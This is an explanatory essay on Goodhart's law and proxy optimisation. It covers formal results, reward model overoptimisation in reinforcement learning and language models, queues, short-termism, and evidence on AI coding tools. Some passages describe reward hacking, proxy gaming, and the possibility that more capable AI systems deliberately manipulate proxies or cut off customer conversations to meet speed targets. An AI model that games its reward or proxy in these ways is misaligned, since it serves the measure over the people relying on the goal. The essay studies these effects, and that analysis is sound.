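In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure M as the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ (M = G + ξ) and study the correlation between M and G among the options with the highest values of M. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation falls to zero, which makes further optimisation useless, and strong if it turns negative, which makes further optimisation harmful.

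Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that goal and discrepancy are independent. They also add a benign case, in which the correlation fades among the top scorers but the goal still climbs towards its maximum. The best-of-1,000 example is benign. (One line of their set-up writes the goal as measure plus discrepancy, but their results use the same form as the 2024 work.)

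The two works define "weak" and "strong" differently. In the 2025 work, "weak" means that the goal stays below its best possible value however hard one optimises, and "strong" means that it falls to its worst possible value.

| Goal and discrepancy | What optimisation does to the goal | 2024 name | 2025 name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, both normal | Keeps rising | Very weak | Benign |
| Independent, goal has a maximum, exponential discrepancy | Rises, then levels off | Weak | Weak |
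| Independent, goal has a maximum, power-law discrepancy | Rises, then falls back to its average | Strong | Weak |
| Independent, both power laws, goal's tail heavier | Keeps rising, and M becomes an excellent guide | None | None |
| Dependent, with the heaviest errors where the goal is worst | Ends at its worst value | Infinite, if the goal has no minimum | Strong |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from the power-law case. When the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, keeping less than about the top half of the options can be counterproductive, and safely picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures apply to a goal with a maximum, where most of the available gain comes early. In the table of heavy-tailed errors, where the goal had no maximum, narrowing the choice from the top 10% to the top 1% still helped at a correlation of 0.71.

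Dependence between the goal and the discrepancy can matter as much as the tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi first assume that both are normally distributed. If the goal has variance *a*, the discrepancy has variance *b* and their covariance is *c*, then the expected goal value above a high cut-off *m* is about *m*(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*). With *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, the fraction is one half. They require the goal to vary more than the discrepancy, which keeps the fraction positive. Without that condition, a large discrepancy that tends to be high where the goal is low can make it negative. Because the relationship is linear, optimising harder can't turn a gain into a loss. If the fraction is negative, raising the proxy lowers the expected goal value from the start, and a simple trial would reveal this.

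The outcome is worse in their other example, where the goal follows an exponential distribution, the discrepancy has a heavy tail, and large discrepancies go with small goal values. Optimising the measure then drives the goal to zero, its minimum. A support desk would resemble this case if the very fastest closures were mostly conversations that the system had cut off. In this example, the goal falls faster when the discrepancy's tail is lighter, so a lighter tail isn't always safer.

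Choosing the option that scores highest on a proxy can give a poor result even when the proxy correlates well with the goal overall. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated this with 100,000 settings of a toy recommendation algorithm, using a measure that underestimated how far past recommendations would shape a user's tastes. Over all the settings, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, which many analysts would consider good. But the setting with the highest measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best setting scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that such a simple model is not compelling evidence about real platforms.

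### When effort can move between tasks

All of these results concern a choice among existing options. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom instead studied a worker who divides her effort among several tasks, only some of which her employer can measure. If effort on one task makes effort on another more tiring, a stronger reward for the measured task leads her to put less effort into the unmeasured one.

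In a simplified model, a support agent on a flat wage puts 1 unit of effort into speed and 1 into care, because she takes some pride in her work. The number *k* measures how strongly effort on either task adds to the strain of the other. If she earns a bonus of *α* for each unit of speed, her effort on speed rises by *α*/(1 − *k*²) and her effort on care falls by *kα*/(1 − *k*²). If *k* is 0.5 and the bonus is 0.6, her effort on speed rises from 1 to 1.8 and her effort on care falls from 1 to 0.6.

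Whether the company gains depends on how much care is worth relative to speed. If a unit of speed brings in $1 and a unit of care $3, the total drops from $4.00 to $3.60, even before the company pays the bonus. If each brings in $1, the total rises from $2.00 to $2.40. In general, a small bonus helps only if the value of speed exceeds *k* times the value of care. Otherwise the best bonus is zero, however accurately the company can time its staff. Holmström and Milgrom used this reasoning to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when part of a job is easy to measure. In their full model, workers also dislike risk, which is another reason to keep the reward weak when the measure is noisy.

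The drain disappears if *k* is zero and reverses if *k* is negative. Learning a product thoroughly, for example, can make an agent both quicker and more accurate. With *k* at −0.5, the same bonus lifts care to 1.4 and the total to $6.00. The drain is also small if the worker would neglect care on a flat wage anyway. A company that can check care separately can reward both tasks or give them to different people, as Taylor's ball-bearing factory did with its inspectors.

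A limit on the length of an AI system's replies or on its computing time makes its tasks compete much as they do for a person, even though the system doesn't get tired or take pride in its work. If training rewards only speed, careful habits the system learned earlier can erode because the reward doesn't reinforce them.

Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, applied the multitask idea to whole fields that compete on a proxy, such as companies on profit or hospitals on patient numbers. In his simulation, the proxy and the goal are two directions with an angle between them, and work aimed purely at the proxy advances the goal in proportion to the cosine of that angle. At 60 degrees, competitors who care only about the proxy still achieve half as much for the goal as for the proxy, so a good enough proxy does some good even when everyone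 games it. At 120 degrees, their work harms the goal. The simulated fields settled at a fairly stable level of corruption, which depended on the angle and on how much people cared about doing their jobs well. These results come from a model, not from measurements of any real field.

### Rewards that rise and then fall

In a simulation, machine-learning researchers can know the true goal, so they can measure what happens to it as a proxy is optimised. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) built thousands of small artificial worlds, such as grids that an agent crosses to reach a reward. For each world they generated a true reward and a series of proxies that differed from it to varying degrees, then optimised each proxy harder and harder. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward peaked and then declined. They call the effect "common (albeit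 not universal)", and the percentage depends on how they generated the worlds and the proxies.

Their geometric explanation represents everything the agent could do as a solid with flat faces, and each reward as a direction through it. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, an agent that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction improves on both. Eventually it reaches a face and can raise the proxy further only by moving along that face, which may reduce the true reward. Similarly, a support desk might first get faster by removing waste, which helps everyone, but once the waste is gone it could get faster only by giving something up.

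Karwowski and colleagues also devised a rule for stopping optimisation early, which requires knowing the greatest possible angle between proxy and goal. The rule prevented the decline in every experiment, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the kind of environment. They also found that short-sighted agents suffered less from the effect, although a short horizon can cause other problems, such as harms that occur after the measured period ends.

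Gao and colleagues studied the effect in language models. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people will prefer, and then optimise a language model for the reward model's scores. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on answers labelled by the gold model, then optimised for the proxies' scores using either reinforcement learning or best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

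The gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-*n* sampling it followed the formula *d*(*α* − *βd*), where *d* measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the original ones, and *α* and *β* are constants the researchers fitted to the data. (*d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers. It then predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is a much better test than fitting existing data.

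Regressional error, or noise in the proxy, can't by itself make the true score fall as the proxy is optimised harder. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" therefore attributes the fall mostly to the extremal mechanism, in which optimisation reaches cases where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. For instance, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy will keep favouring length after it has stopped helping. Larger reward models and more data reduced the effect.

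These experiments used older and smaller models than today's, but later work confirms the central finding, with some limits. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in training methods without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't remove it.

Kwa and colleagues examined the usual safeguard, which is to penalise a system for moving too far from its starting point. They proved that if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a system can earn an enormous proxy reward while hardly moving and doing no better on the goal. In two open reward models they tested, the scores appeared mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on random text. That is reassuring, though they measured the spread of the scores and not of the errors. Several of their theorems also assume that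 errors are independent of the goal, which they say doesn't seem to be true in practice.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the most recent large test, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) examine how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 choices made by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, then picked from as many as 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the theory behind this law, the gain can't exceed a limit set by the smaller of the distance that optimisation covers and the logarithm of the amount of data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data's part of that limit by only about 40%.

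This law still fitted fairly well when the researchers added noise that flipped a third of the choices. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact curve is less certain than the slow growth. Aouad and colleagues compare the process to picking from a series of normal draws with noisy feedback, which is close to the best-of-1,000 example. But they located each peak using the gold score, so a developer who has only the proxy can't tell when to stop. The researchers have not yet tested the law with human judges or on a model trained against the proxy.

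*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, in its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless people specify the proxy in astronomical detail. It also proves that some proxies lead to better results than the present state of affairs if the agent's capabilities are limited tightly enough, a result the paper calls Goldilocks' law. Both theorems are consistent with the experiments, in which moderate optimisation pressure usually helped. Neither theorem establishes how capable an actual system would have to be to become dangerous.

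### From what can happen to what will

It is reasonable to accept all of these theorems and still doubt that any of them applies to a particular support desk. Four out of five of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments showed no decline, the theorems hold only under their assumptions, and the distribution of real errors is rarely known. The formal work is most useful as a guide to which facts to look up.

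How far a proxy can be trusted depends partly on the number of options being compared. A company that compares three suppliers puts so little optimisation pressure on the proxy that an ordinary correlation with the goal may be enough. A company that automatically tests 100,000 prompts needs to know about the proxy's errors among the highest scorers. It can learn something about them by measuring the goal directly for a few of those prompts. If their results on the goal are ordinary, errors probably dominate the ranking. If their results are unusually bad, large errors probably go with poor results.

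The company should also check whether the search has gone beyond the range its data cover. Data on 12-minute tickets support a move to 10 minutes far better than a move to 2. It should also check whether its changes work through whatever originally linked the proxy to the goal. Better training may raise both speed and quality, while a cap on conversation length affects only speed. Finally, it should ask who gains from a better score and whether the measured task takes time or effort from an unmeasured one. If these checks reveal no problems, the company has little reason to expect these mechanisms to cause a reversal, and it can push for more speed with some confidence.

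AI makes it more likely that optimising a proxy harder will move it away from the goal, mainly because AI widens the search. A human team might try a dozen ways to shorten a call, while software can try a million. If the proxy's errors are normally distributed, the wider search helps, and choosing the best of a million options instead of the best of 1,000 increases the gain on the goal by about half. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the wider search can wipe out most of the gain. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes the gap between proxy and goal as a property of the evaluator, the component that scores the work, rather than of the agents' intentions. Two systems with the same evaluator can therefore get quite different results if one searches more aggressively. More capable systems may also manipulate the proxy deliberately, an adversarial mechanism that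 Gao and colleagues left out because their models were too weak to do this.

The speed of optimisation also matters. When staff let service get worse over a year, customers have time to complain and managers have time to react. Software can cause the same decline overnight, before anyone has measured the goal.

Automation also removes people who might notice that the proxy no longer serves the goal. A clerk told to close every ticket within 90 seconds will soon tell a colleague that the rule is absurd, and may quietly ignore it for a customer in real trouble. If software handles the tickets alone, the company loses both the complaint and the exception. It can pay people to read a sample of conversations to replace them, but that reduces the saving that made the software attractive.

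## Why can a faster step give a small or negative gain over time?

Speeding up one step of a process can bring only a small gain, or a gain that later becomes a loss, even if nobody games the measure or means any harm. The step may take little of the total time, its extra output may wait in a queue, or the speed may reduce something valuable that nobody measures, such as customers' trust.

### The share of the process that gets faster

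Suppose a software project takes 100 days from request to release, and programmers spend 30 of those days writing code. If an AI system makes coding ten times faster, coding takes 3 days and the whole project takes 73, so delivery is 100/73 = 1.37 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the other 70 days would remain, and delivery would be only 1.43 times faster.

This is an example of Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. If a step takes a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Halving the other 70 days would make delivery 1.54 times faster, a larger gain than making coding ten times faster.

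Nobody knows precisely what share of software work is coding, and it varies a lot. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026), a review of research on AI coding tools, estimates that writing and testing code makes up roughly 25–35% of the work of making software, but gives no source. At those shares, a tenfold speed-up in writing and testing code would make delivery between 1.29 and 1.46 times faster. Someone who spends 90% of her time coding, perhaps on a small program for her own use, would finish 5.3 times faster.

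Amdahl's law explains why the gain can be small, but the gain is negative only if faster coding also lengthens the other steps. In the example, faster coding saves 27 days, so the project finishes no sooner if the other steps grow from 70 days to 97, or by 39%. Programmers who skip planning because code is now quick to write could easily lose that much time to rework.

The formula also assumes that the steps follow one another and that the amount of work stays the same. If a second team needs 40 days to prepare data while the programmers write code, faster coding saves no time. But John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with faster computers often take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. A software team could use the same 30 days of coding to build ten prototypes and release the best. The project would still take 100 days, so a manager who looked only at delivery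 time would miss the improvement.

### Queues and spare capacity

The other steps can also take longer because work piles up in front of them. Suppose one reviewer checks every code change and can handle an average of 10 a day (these numbers are invented too). If programmers send her 8 a day, each change takes half a day on average, including both the wait and the review. If an AI system helps them send 9.5 a day, each change takes 2 days on average. If they send 12 a day, the backlog grows without limit.

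In the simplest model of a queue, the average time to clear is 1/(capacity − arrivals), as long as arrivals stay below capacity.

| Changes sent per day | Share of reviewer's time in use | Average time to clear | Changes waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days | 99 |
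| 12 | 100% | Keeps rising | Grows by about 2 a day |

The formula assumes that changes arrive independently at a steady average rate, that one reviewer reviews them in order, and that nobody withdraws a change. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. The results are long-run averages, so a queue that has just become busy will be shorter than the table shows.

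The last column comes from Little's law, named after the operations researcher John Little. The average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one spends there. This holds for almost any pattern of arrivals and reviews, provided the system is stable over the long run. A manager with no record of waiting times can therefore estimate them. If she usually sees 19 open changes and 9.5 arrive each day, the average change takes 2 days.

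Waits rise so steeply because work arrives irregularly. A reviewer can't use Monday morning's free time to handle work that arrives on Tuesday afternoon, and the less spare time she has, the longer each burst of work delays everything behind it. High utilisation therefore conflicts with short waits, even though managers may want both.

Measures of efficiency improve as utilisation rises. If the reviewer costs $800 a day, each review costs $100 when she gets 8 changes a day and $84 when she gets 9.5. Her throughput rises by 19% and her idle time falls from a fifth of the day to a twentieth, but each change takes four times as long to get approved. If the time to write a change has fallen from a day to half a day, the total time from starting a change to getting it approved still rises from 1.5 days to 2.5.

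Spare capacity also speeds recovery. Suppose the reviewer comes back from an illness to 30 extra changes. If 8 new changes arrive each day, she can clear 2 of the extra ones daily and needs about 15 days to catch up. If 9.5 arrive each day, she needs about 60 days.

The conflict is weaker in some kinds of work. If changes arrived at exact intervals and every review took equally long, the reviewer could be busy all day without any queue. If reviews took equally long but arrivals still varied, the average wait before a review would halve from 1.9 days to 0.95 at 9.5 changes a day. Two such reviewers sharing a queue of 19 changes a day would clear each one in about 1 day instead of 2, even with review times as variable as before. High utilisation does little harm if nobody minds waiting, as when a library scans its old newspapers over ten years.

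The company still benefits when 12 changes arrive a day, because the reviewer approves 10 a day instead of 8. A 50% rise in code sent for review therefore becomes a 25% rise in approved code. Farrag identifies code review as a bottleneck of this kind in teams that use AI tools. Real backlogs don't grow for ever, because programmers hold work back, managers hire another reviewer, or the reviewer starts to skim, which shortens the queue but lets more bad code through.

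### Stocks that run down unseen

Code quality, staff skill, customer trust and spare capacity are stocks, which people build up over time and draw on in their daily work. Most management reports cover flows, such as tickets closed or wages paid this month, so the reports can improve for a long time while a process runs down a stock. For example, a programmer who takes a shortcut today leaves technical debt, which makes later changes slower or riskier. One shortcut has little effect, but a hundred might add an hour to every future change.

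In an invented example, a company makes a change that gains 10 units of value a month, but each month of use adds 1 unit to the monthly cost from then on. The company's net gain is 10 units in the first month, 9 in the second and 8 in the third. Its total net gain after *n* months is *n*(21 − *n*)/2.

Suppose it instead put 2 units a month into upkeep, such as repairing shortcuts or giving staff time to practise, and this stopped the losses from growing. The net gain would then stay at 8 units a month.

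| Month | Balance that month, no upkeep | Running total, no upkeep | Running total, with upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 24 |
| 5 | 6 | 40 | 40 |
| 11 | 0 | 55 | 88 |
| 21 | −10 | 0 | 168 |
| 24 | −13 | −36 | 192 |

Without upkeep, the monthly balance turns negative after month 11 and the running total after month 21. A three-month trial would show only gains, and a company that ran both versions for that long would choose the one without upkeep, because it gains 27 units and the other gains 24. Ordinary monthly variation of a few units would hide the decline from 10 to 9 to 8.

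Ending the change in time may not preserve the gain. If the company ends it after month 11 and the damage doesn't repair itself, the company still loses 11 units a month to that damage, and the 55-unit gain is gone in another five months.

Not every stock drains like this. If the cost levelled off at 6 units a month, the company would permanently keep a net gain of 4 units a month. Some stocks refill, as when customers forgive a bad month. Researchers have measured real losses in software projects and in workers' skills, but the numbers in this example are invented and show only that a short trial can miss such losses.

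### Stein's model of short-sighted managers

A manager may understand all of this and still run down the stock, because other people judge her by current results. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, modelled this problem with rational managers and investors. In his model, a company's earnings have a lasting part, which drifts over time, and a temporary part, which is luck. Investors see only the total and use it to forecast later earnings. Managers can secretly raise this year's earnings by giving up a larger amount of next year's, for example by cutting the service that keeps clients loyal. They care about long-run earnings but also about today's share price, perhaps because they plan to sell shares or fear a takeover.

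Investors aren't fooled, because they work out how much managers will inflate earnings and subtract it. But a manager who stopped inflating would hurt herself, because investors would still subtract the same amount and conclude that her company was doing badly. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if managers didn't inflate earnings and investors didn't expect it, but then each manager would have a reason to start.

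Let *r* be the yearly return investors require, *π* the share of their stock that managers sell at today's price, and *α* the weight investors give to the latest earnings in their forecasts. Managers keep borrowing from next year until the last extra dollar today costs them this many dollars next year:

(1 + *r*)/(1 − *π*) × (1 + *πα*/*r*)

If *r* is 10% and *α* is 0.5 (both invented values), an extra dollar of earnings leads investors to expect another 50 cents every year, which adds $5 to their valuation of the company. Managers who sell 5% of their shares will then give up as much as $1.45 next year to gain the last dollar now. If they sold none, they would give up at most $1.10, which is what a dollar today is worth next year to long-term owners.

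The model applies to spending that outsiders can't easily tell apart from ordinary costs. Investors can see a new factory, but not whether extra staff to serve clients are an investment or a waste. A company may also charge low prices to win customers for the future. If investor pressure makes it give up this strategy, its margin rises, and Stein warns that people could easily mistake this for greater efficiency. Aghion and Stein (2008) later treated the choice between growth and margins as a multitask problem of the kind Holmström and Milgrom had described.

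By the same logic, the head of a support desk might sacrifice customers' trust if her board judges the desk's new AI system by this quarter's cost per ticket. The pressure to do this should be weaker where current figures are a poor guide to later ones, as in Stein's example of start-ups whose product doesn't exist yet. He also argues that companies with plenty of spare cash can be more patient, because they don't have to impress investors to sell new shares.

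### The dispute over corporate short-termism

Economists still disagree about how much harm this does in practice. In *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, Terry (2023) compared large American companies that just met analysts' profit forecasts with those that just missed. Companies that just met the forecast had 4.4 percentage points lower growth in research and development (R&D) spending, and weaker growth in patents over the next four years. Investment in buildings and machines showed no clear difference. Accounting rules spread the cost of buildings and machines over years, but subtract R&D from profit at once. Chief executives and finance chiefs earned 3.6% more at companies that just met the forecast.

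Terry stresses that these comparisons aren't causal. For example, a company with a stronger business can cut research to hit a target with less harm to itself, so it is more likely to be in the group that just met the forecast. He also built a model in which managers overspend on research because they enjoy the prestige. In the model, pressure to meet targets restrains them and raises the value of their companies by about 1%, which benefits shareholders. But research also benefits customers and other companies, so the cuts slow economic growth by 0.05 percentage points a year and lower society's welfare by about 1%.

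Kaplan (2017), in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, doubts that short-termism has done much damage. He acknowledges a survey in which 78% of 401 financial executives said they would sacrifice long-term value to smooth earnings. But critics had been warning about short-termism since around 1980, and if they were right, American companies should have been doing badly by 2017. Instead, profits were close to their highest share of national income since the early 1950s. If companies had been neglecting long-term opportunities, venture capital funds, which can wait ten years for results, should also have been unusually profitable, but their returns were mostly unremarkable apart from the years around the internet boom. Share prices were also high relative to earnings, which is hard to explain if investors expected years of underinvestment to slow growth.

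Kaplan's argument counts heavily against a large loss across the whole economy but much less against a small one, because a drag of 0.05 points a year would be almost impossible to see in national profits or share prices. High profits can also come from weak competition, and high share prices from low interest rates, as he partly concedes. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* also finds mixed evidence. It cites surveys in which companies demand higher returns than their cost of capital justifies, as Stein's model predicts, but also record spending on R&D.

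Reporting less often may not reduce short-termism. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a proposal from the American securities regulator, would let companies report twice a year instead of every quarter. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, or CCMR (2026), an American research group, replied that short-termism, if it exists, probably has several interacting causes that less frequent reports may not address. Britain dropped its quarterly requirement in 2014, and studies found no major differences in the financial performance of companies that chose to report twice a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Proposed Rules Could Decrease Reporting Requirements For Public Companies* (2026). This is only weak evidence about the effect of the rule, because companies chose for themselves how often to report, and many kept reporting quarterly because investors wanted it.

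### When the early gain is worth taking

A company can be right to take a gain now and pay for it later. Suppose a shortcut saves $100,000 today but forces a $150,000 rewrite in ten years. If the company can earn 5% a year, the saving grows to about $163,000, which more than pays for the rewrite. At 3% it grows to only $134,000, and the shortcut is a mistake. The case for the shortcut is stronger if the product might fail within two years, because a failed product won't need the rewrite. Stein's managers are short-sighted only because they discount the future much more heavily than at *r*.

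Discounting favours the early gain when the loss is limited, comes much later and falls on the same people who benefit. It helps little when the loss keeps growing. If the company in the 10-unit example never repaired the damage or ended the change, its early gains could offset the later losses only if they earned a return of more than 10% a month, or over 200% a year.

The company does much better if it puts 2 units a month into upkeep. In general, reinvestment helps if the money or time goes into something that earns more than the cost it has to cover, and if managers protect that money or time from cuts. A company that saves ten hours a week and immediately cuts staff time by ten hours has none of the saved time left for repairs or training.

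Reinvestment can also make early results look worse than they are. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a "productivity J-curve", in which a major new technology first lowers measured productivity and later raises it. Companies spend heavily on training and reorganisation, but their accounts don't count this spending as investment. A short trial can therefore miss a gain, just as it can miss a loss. Farrag argues that software companies using AI are at the bottom of such a curve. That may be right, but a dip alone can't confirm it, because a technology that never raised productivity would begin with the same dip.

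The most direct argument for speed is that people learn faster. A programmer who discovers a mistake within an hour still remembers what she did, and nobody has built on it yet. Teams can also use fast coding to make changes smaller. Suppose the programmers in the queue example split each of their 8 daily changes in two, and half a change took half as long to review. The reviewer could then handle 20 a day, and each of the 16 would get through review in a quarter of a day.

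Faster testing can also bring large gains. Suppose one idea in ten raises the number of problems a support desk solves by 2%, and the other nine each lower it by 1% (these figures are also invented). A desk that tests one idea every four weeks and keeps only the good ones improves by about 2.6% a year. If an AI system lets it test one every week, it improves by about 11% a year.

But suppose the tests are unreliable, and the desk also adopts a third of the bad ideas. Every ten ideas then bring one gain of 2% and three losses of 1%, so the desk gets about 1.3% worse each year at the old pace and 5% worse at the new one. It would break even if it adopted only two of every nine bad ideas, and below that rate it would improve faster at the new pace.

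Faster cycles help most when each result arrives before the next decision and reflects the goal. A bug that immediately crashes a program meets both conditions. When replies slowly wear down a customer's trust, the result arrives too late, because the customer may not leave for six months. By then, a team that releases a change every week will have released 26, and will struggle to tell which one drove the customer away.

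## What happened to software projects when AI sped up coding?

AI coding tools have greatly increased how much code programmers write. The number of finished programs has risen much less, and studies disagree about how long the gains last. Software is a good place to look for attenuation, fade-out and reversal because programmers' tools record and date most stages of the work.

Most of the evidence comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share projects. Each project has its own repository. Programmers save a batch of related changes as a commit. When a piece of work is ready, they open a pull request, which asks colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the main version. From time to time, the project's developers package it as a release, a numbered version that people can install.

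The tools have also changed. Autocomplete, which became common in 2022, suggests code as the programmer types. Supervised agents, which spread in 2025, edit many files while the programmer watches. Autonomous agents work alone on an assigned task and then submit a pull request.

### Time per task

The most direct test of speed is to choose at random which tasks a programmer may use AI for, then compare the times. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports two trials of this kind. In the first, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on open-source projects they knew well. Their tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data) of 2% to 39% longer. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved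 them 20%.

That result is now out of date as a measure of how AI affects coding speed, but it is still a good reason to distrust programmers' own estimates of the time they save.

The second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning programmers took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference, but METR thinks both probably understate the speed-up.

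The trial may have understated how much time AI saves, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time on five of them but doesn't speed up the rest. AI saves her 25% of her time overall, but if she withholds four of the five tasks it helps with, the trial will show a saving of only about 8%.

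The times are also hard to interpret because some programmers ran an agent on one task while working on another, and couldn't easily say how long either had taken. Some also said that their code quality, or how much testing and documentation they did, differed depending on whether they had used AI. METR believes AI was speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

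### From lines of code to releases

Even an accurate measure of time per task covers only one stage of the work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured six stages in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers before and after they adopted an AI tool. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI in a given week may be using it privately. They also required the comparison developer to have opened a pull request on the matching date, because people often try new tools just as they start a busy period.

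The table shows the average increases between 21 and 30 weeks after adoption. The last column adds up the effects of all three kinds of tool.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
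| Repositories worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | No estimate | 30% |

Commits nearly tripled while releases rose by less than a third, a clear case of attenuation. The comparison is slightly biased against releases, because autonomous agents can't issue them and the researchers have no estimate of what those agents contributed indirectly. With autonomous agents excluded from both figures, commits still rose by 145% and releases by 30%.

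Busy periods probably explain little of the increase in commits. When the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a popular non-AI tool for packaging software, commits settled 23% higher. They treat this as an upper limit on the error, since Docker itself may make people more productive.

The percentages are larger than the increase in total code, however. Demirer and colleagues averaged each developer's percentage change, so if one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55% but total commits rise by only 11%. Supervised agents did raise commits by a larger percentage among less active developers, by 217% in the least active quarter and 62% in the most active.

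The figure for releases is also less certain than the figure for commits, because the researchers could include only developers who had issued a release shortly before adopting the tool. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but hardly at all among those who adopted GitHub's supervised agent or OpenAI's Codex. This may be because the tools differ or because different kinds of developers chose them.

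Lines of code may have risen more than commits partly because AI agents tend to write long-winded code. But long-winded code can't explain why pull requests rose more than releases. Developers also don't seem to have split their work into smaller commits, since the number of lines per commit didn't fall.

### A model of the lost gain

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which every stage combines the previous stage's output with new work, such as review or design. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, describes how easily the output and the new work can replace each other. If *σ* is zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, so extra code achieves nothing without extra review. If *σ* is well above 1, extra code can largely make up for a shortage of review.

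Suppose the output of one stage rises to *A* times its old level while the effort at the next stage stays the same. The next stage's output then rises to this multiple of its old level:

(*θA*^*ρ* + 1 − *θ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

The number *θ* measures how heavily a stage depends on the one before. For small changes, 1% more output from the earlier stage raises the later stage's output by *θ*%.

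The researchers fitted *θ* and *σ* to the autocomplete results, since autocomplete helps only with writing code. The best fit was *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. Autocomplete raised lines of code to 3.28 times their old level. Putting 3.28 into the formula gives 1.54 for files (measured 1.51). Putting each result back into the formula gives the next, which is 1.30 for commits (measured 1.36), 1.19 for pull requests (1.11), 1.13 for repositories (1.14) and 1.09 for releases (1.10).

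With these values, an unlimited supply of free code would raise releases by only 9.4%. Autocomplete's predicted gain of 9.1% is already close to that ceiling, so a tool that only wrote code faster could add almost nothing more.

Agents have increased output more than faster coding alone would, because they also help with later stages. The model predicts that if supervised agents only wrote code, commits would rise by 32% and releases by 9%. The actual rises were 109% and 20%. Autonomous agents raised pull requests far more than the model predicts from their effect on code, presumably because they open pull requests themselves.

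The elasticity of 0.25 is rough, and Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive. They fitted two parameters to five results from a single tool, and assumed that both are the same at every stage. They also assumed that people don't shift effort between stages, but a programmer who saves an hour on writing code can spend it on review and get more of her code released. The low value of *σ* depends heavily on the steep drop between lines and files, and lines of code are an extremely variable measure.

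### New apps and their users

Because a release achieves little if nobody uses it, Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four online stores. Developers added between 30,000 and 50,000 iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New apps on Google Play fell over a long period to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, but have since recovered to about 60,000. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month to 13,000, although that rise began before agents were common. Additions to SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, did not accelerate.

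For the first three stores, the researchers also added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals stayed roughly flat for Apple and Google and kept falling for Chrome. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Attenuation alone would have left at least a small increase in use, so these results go beyond it.

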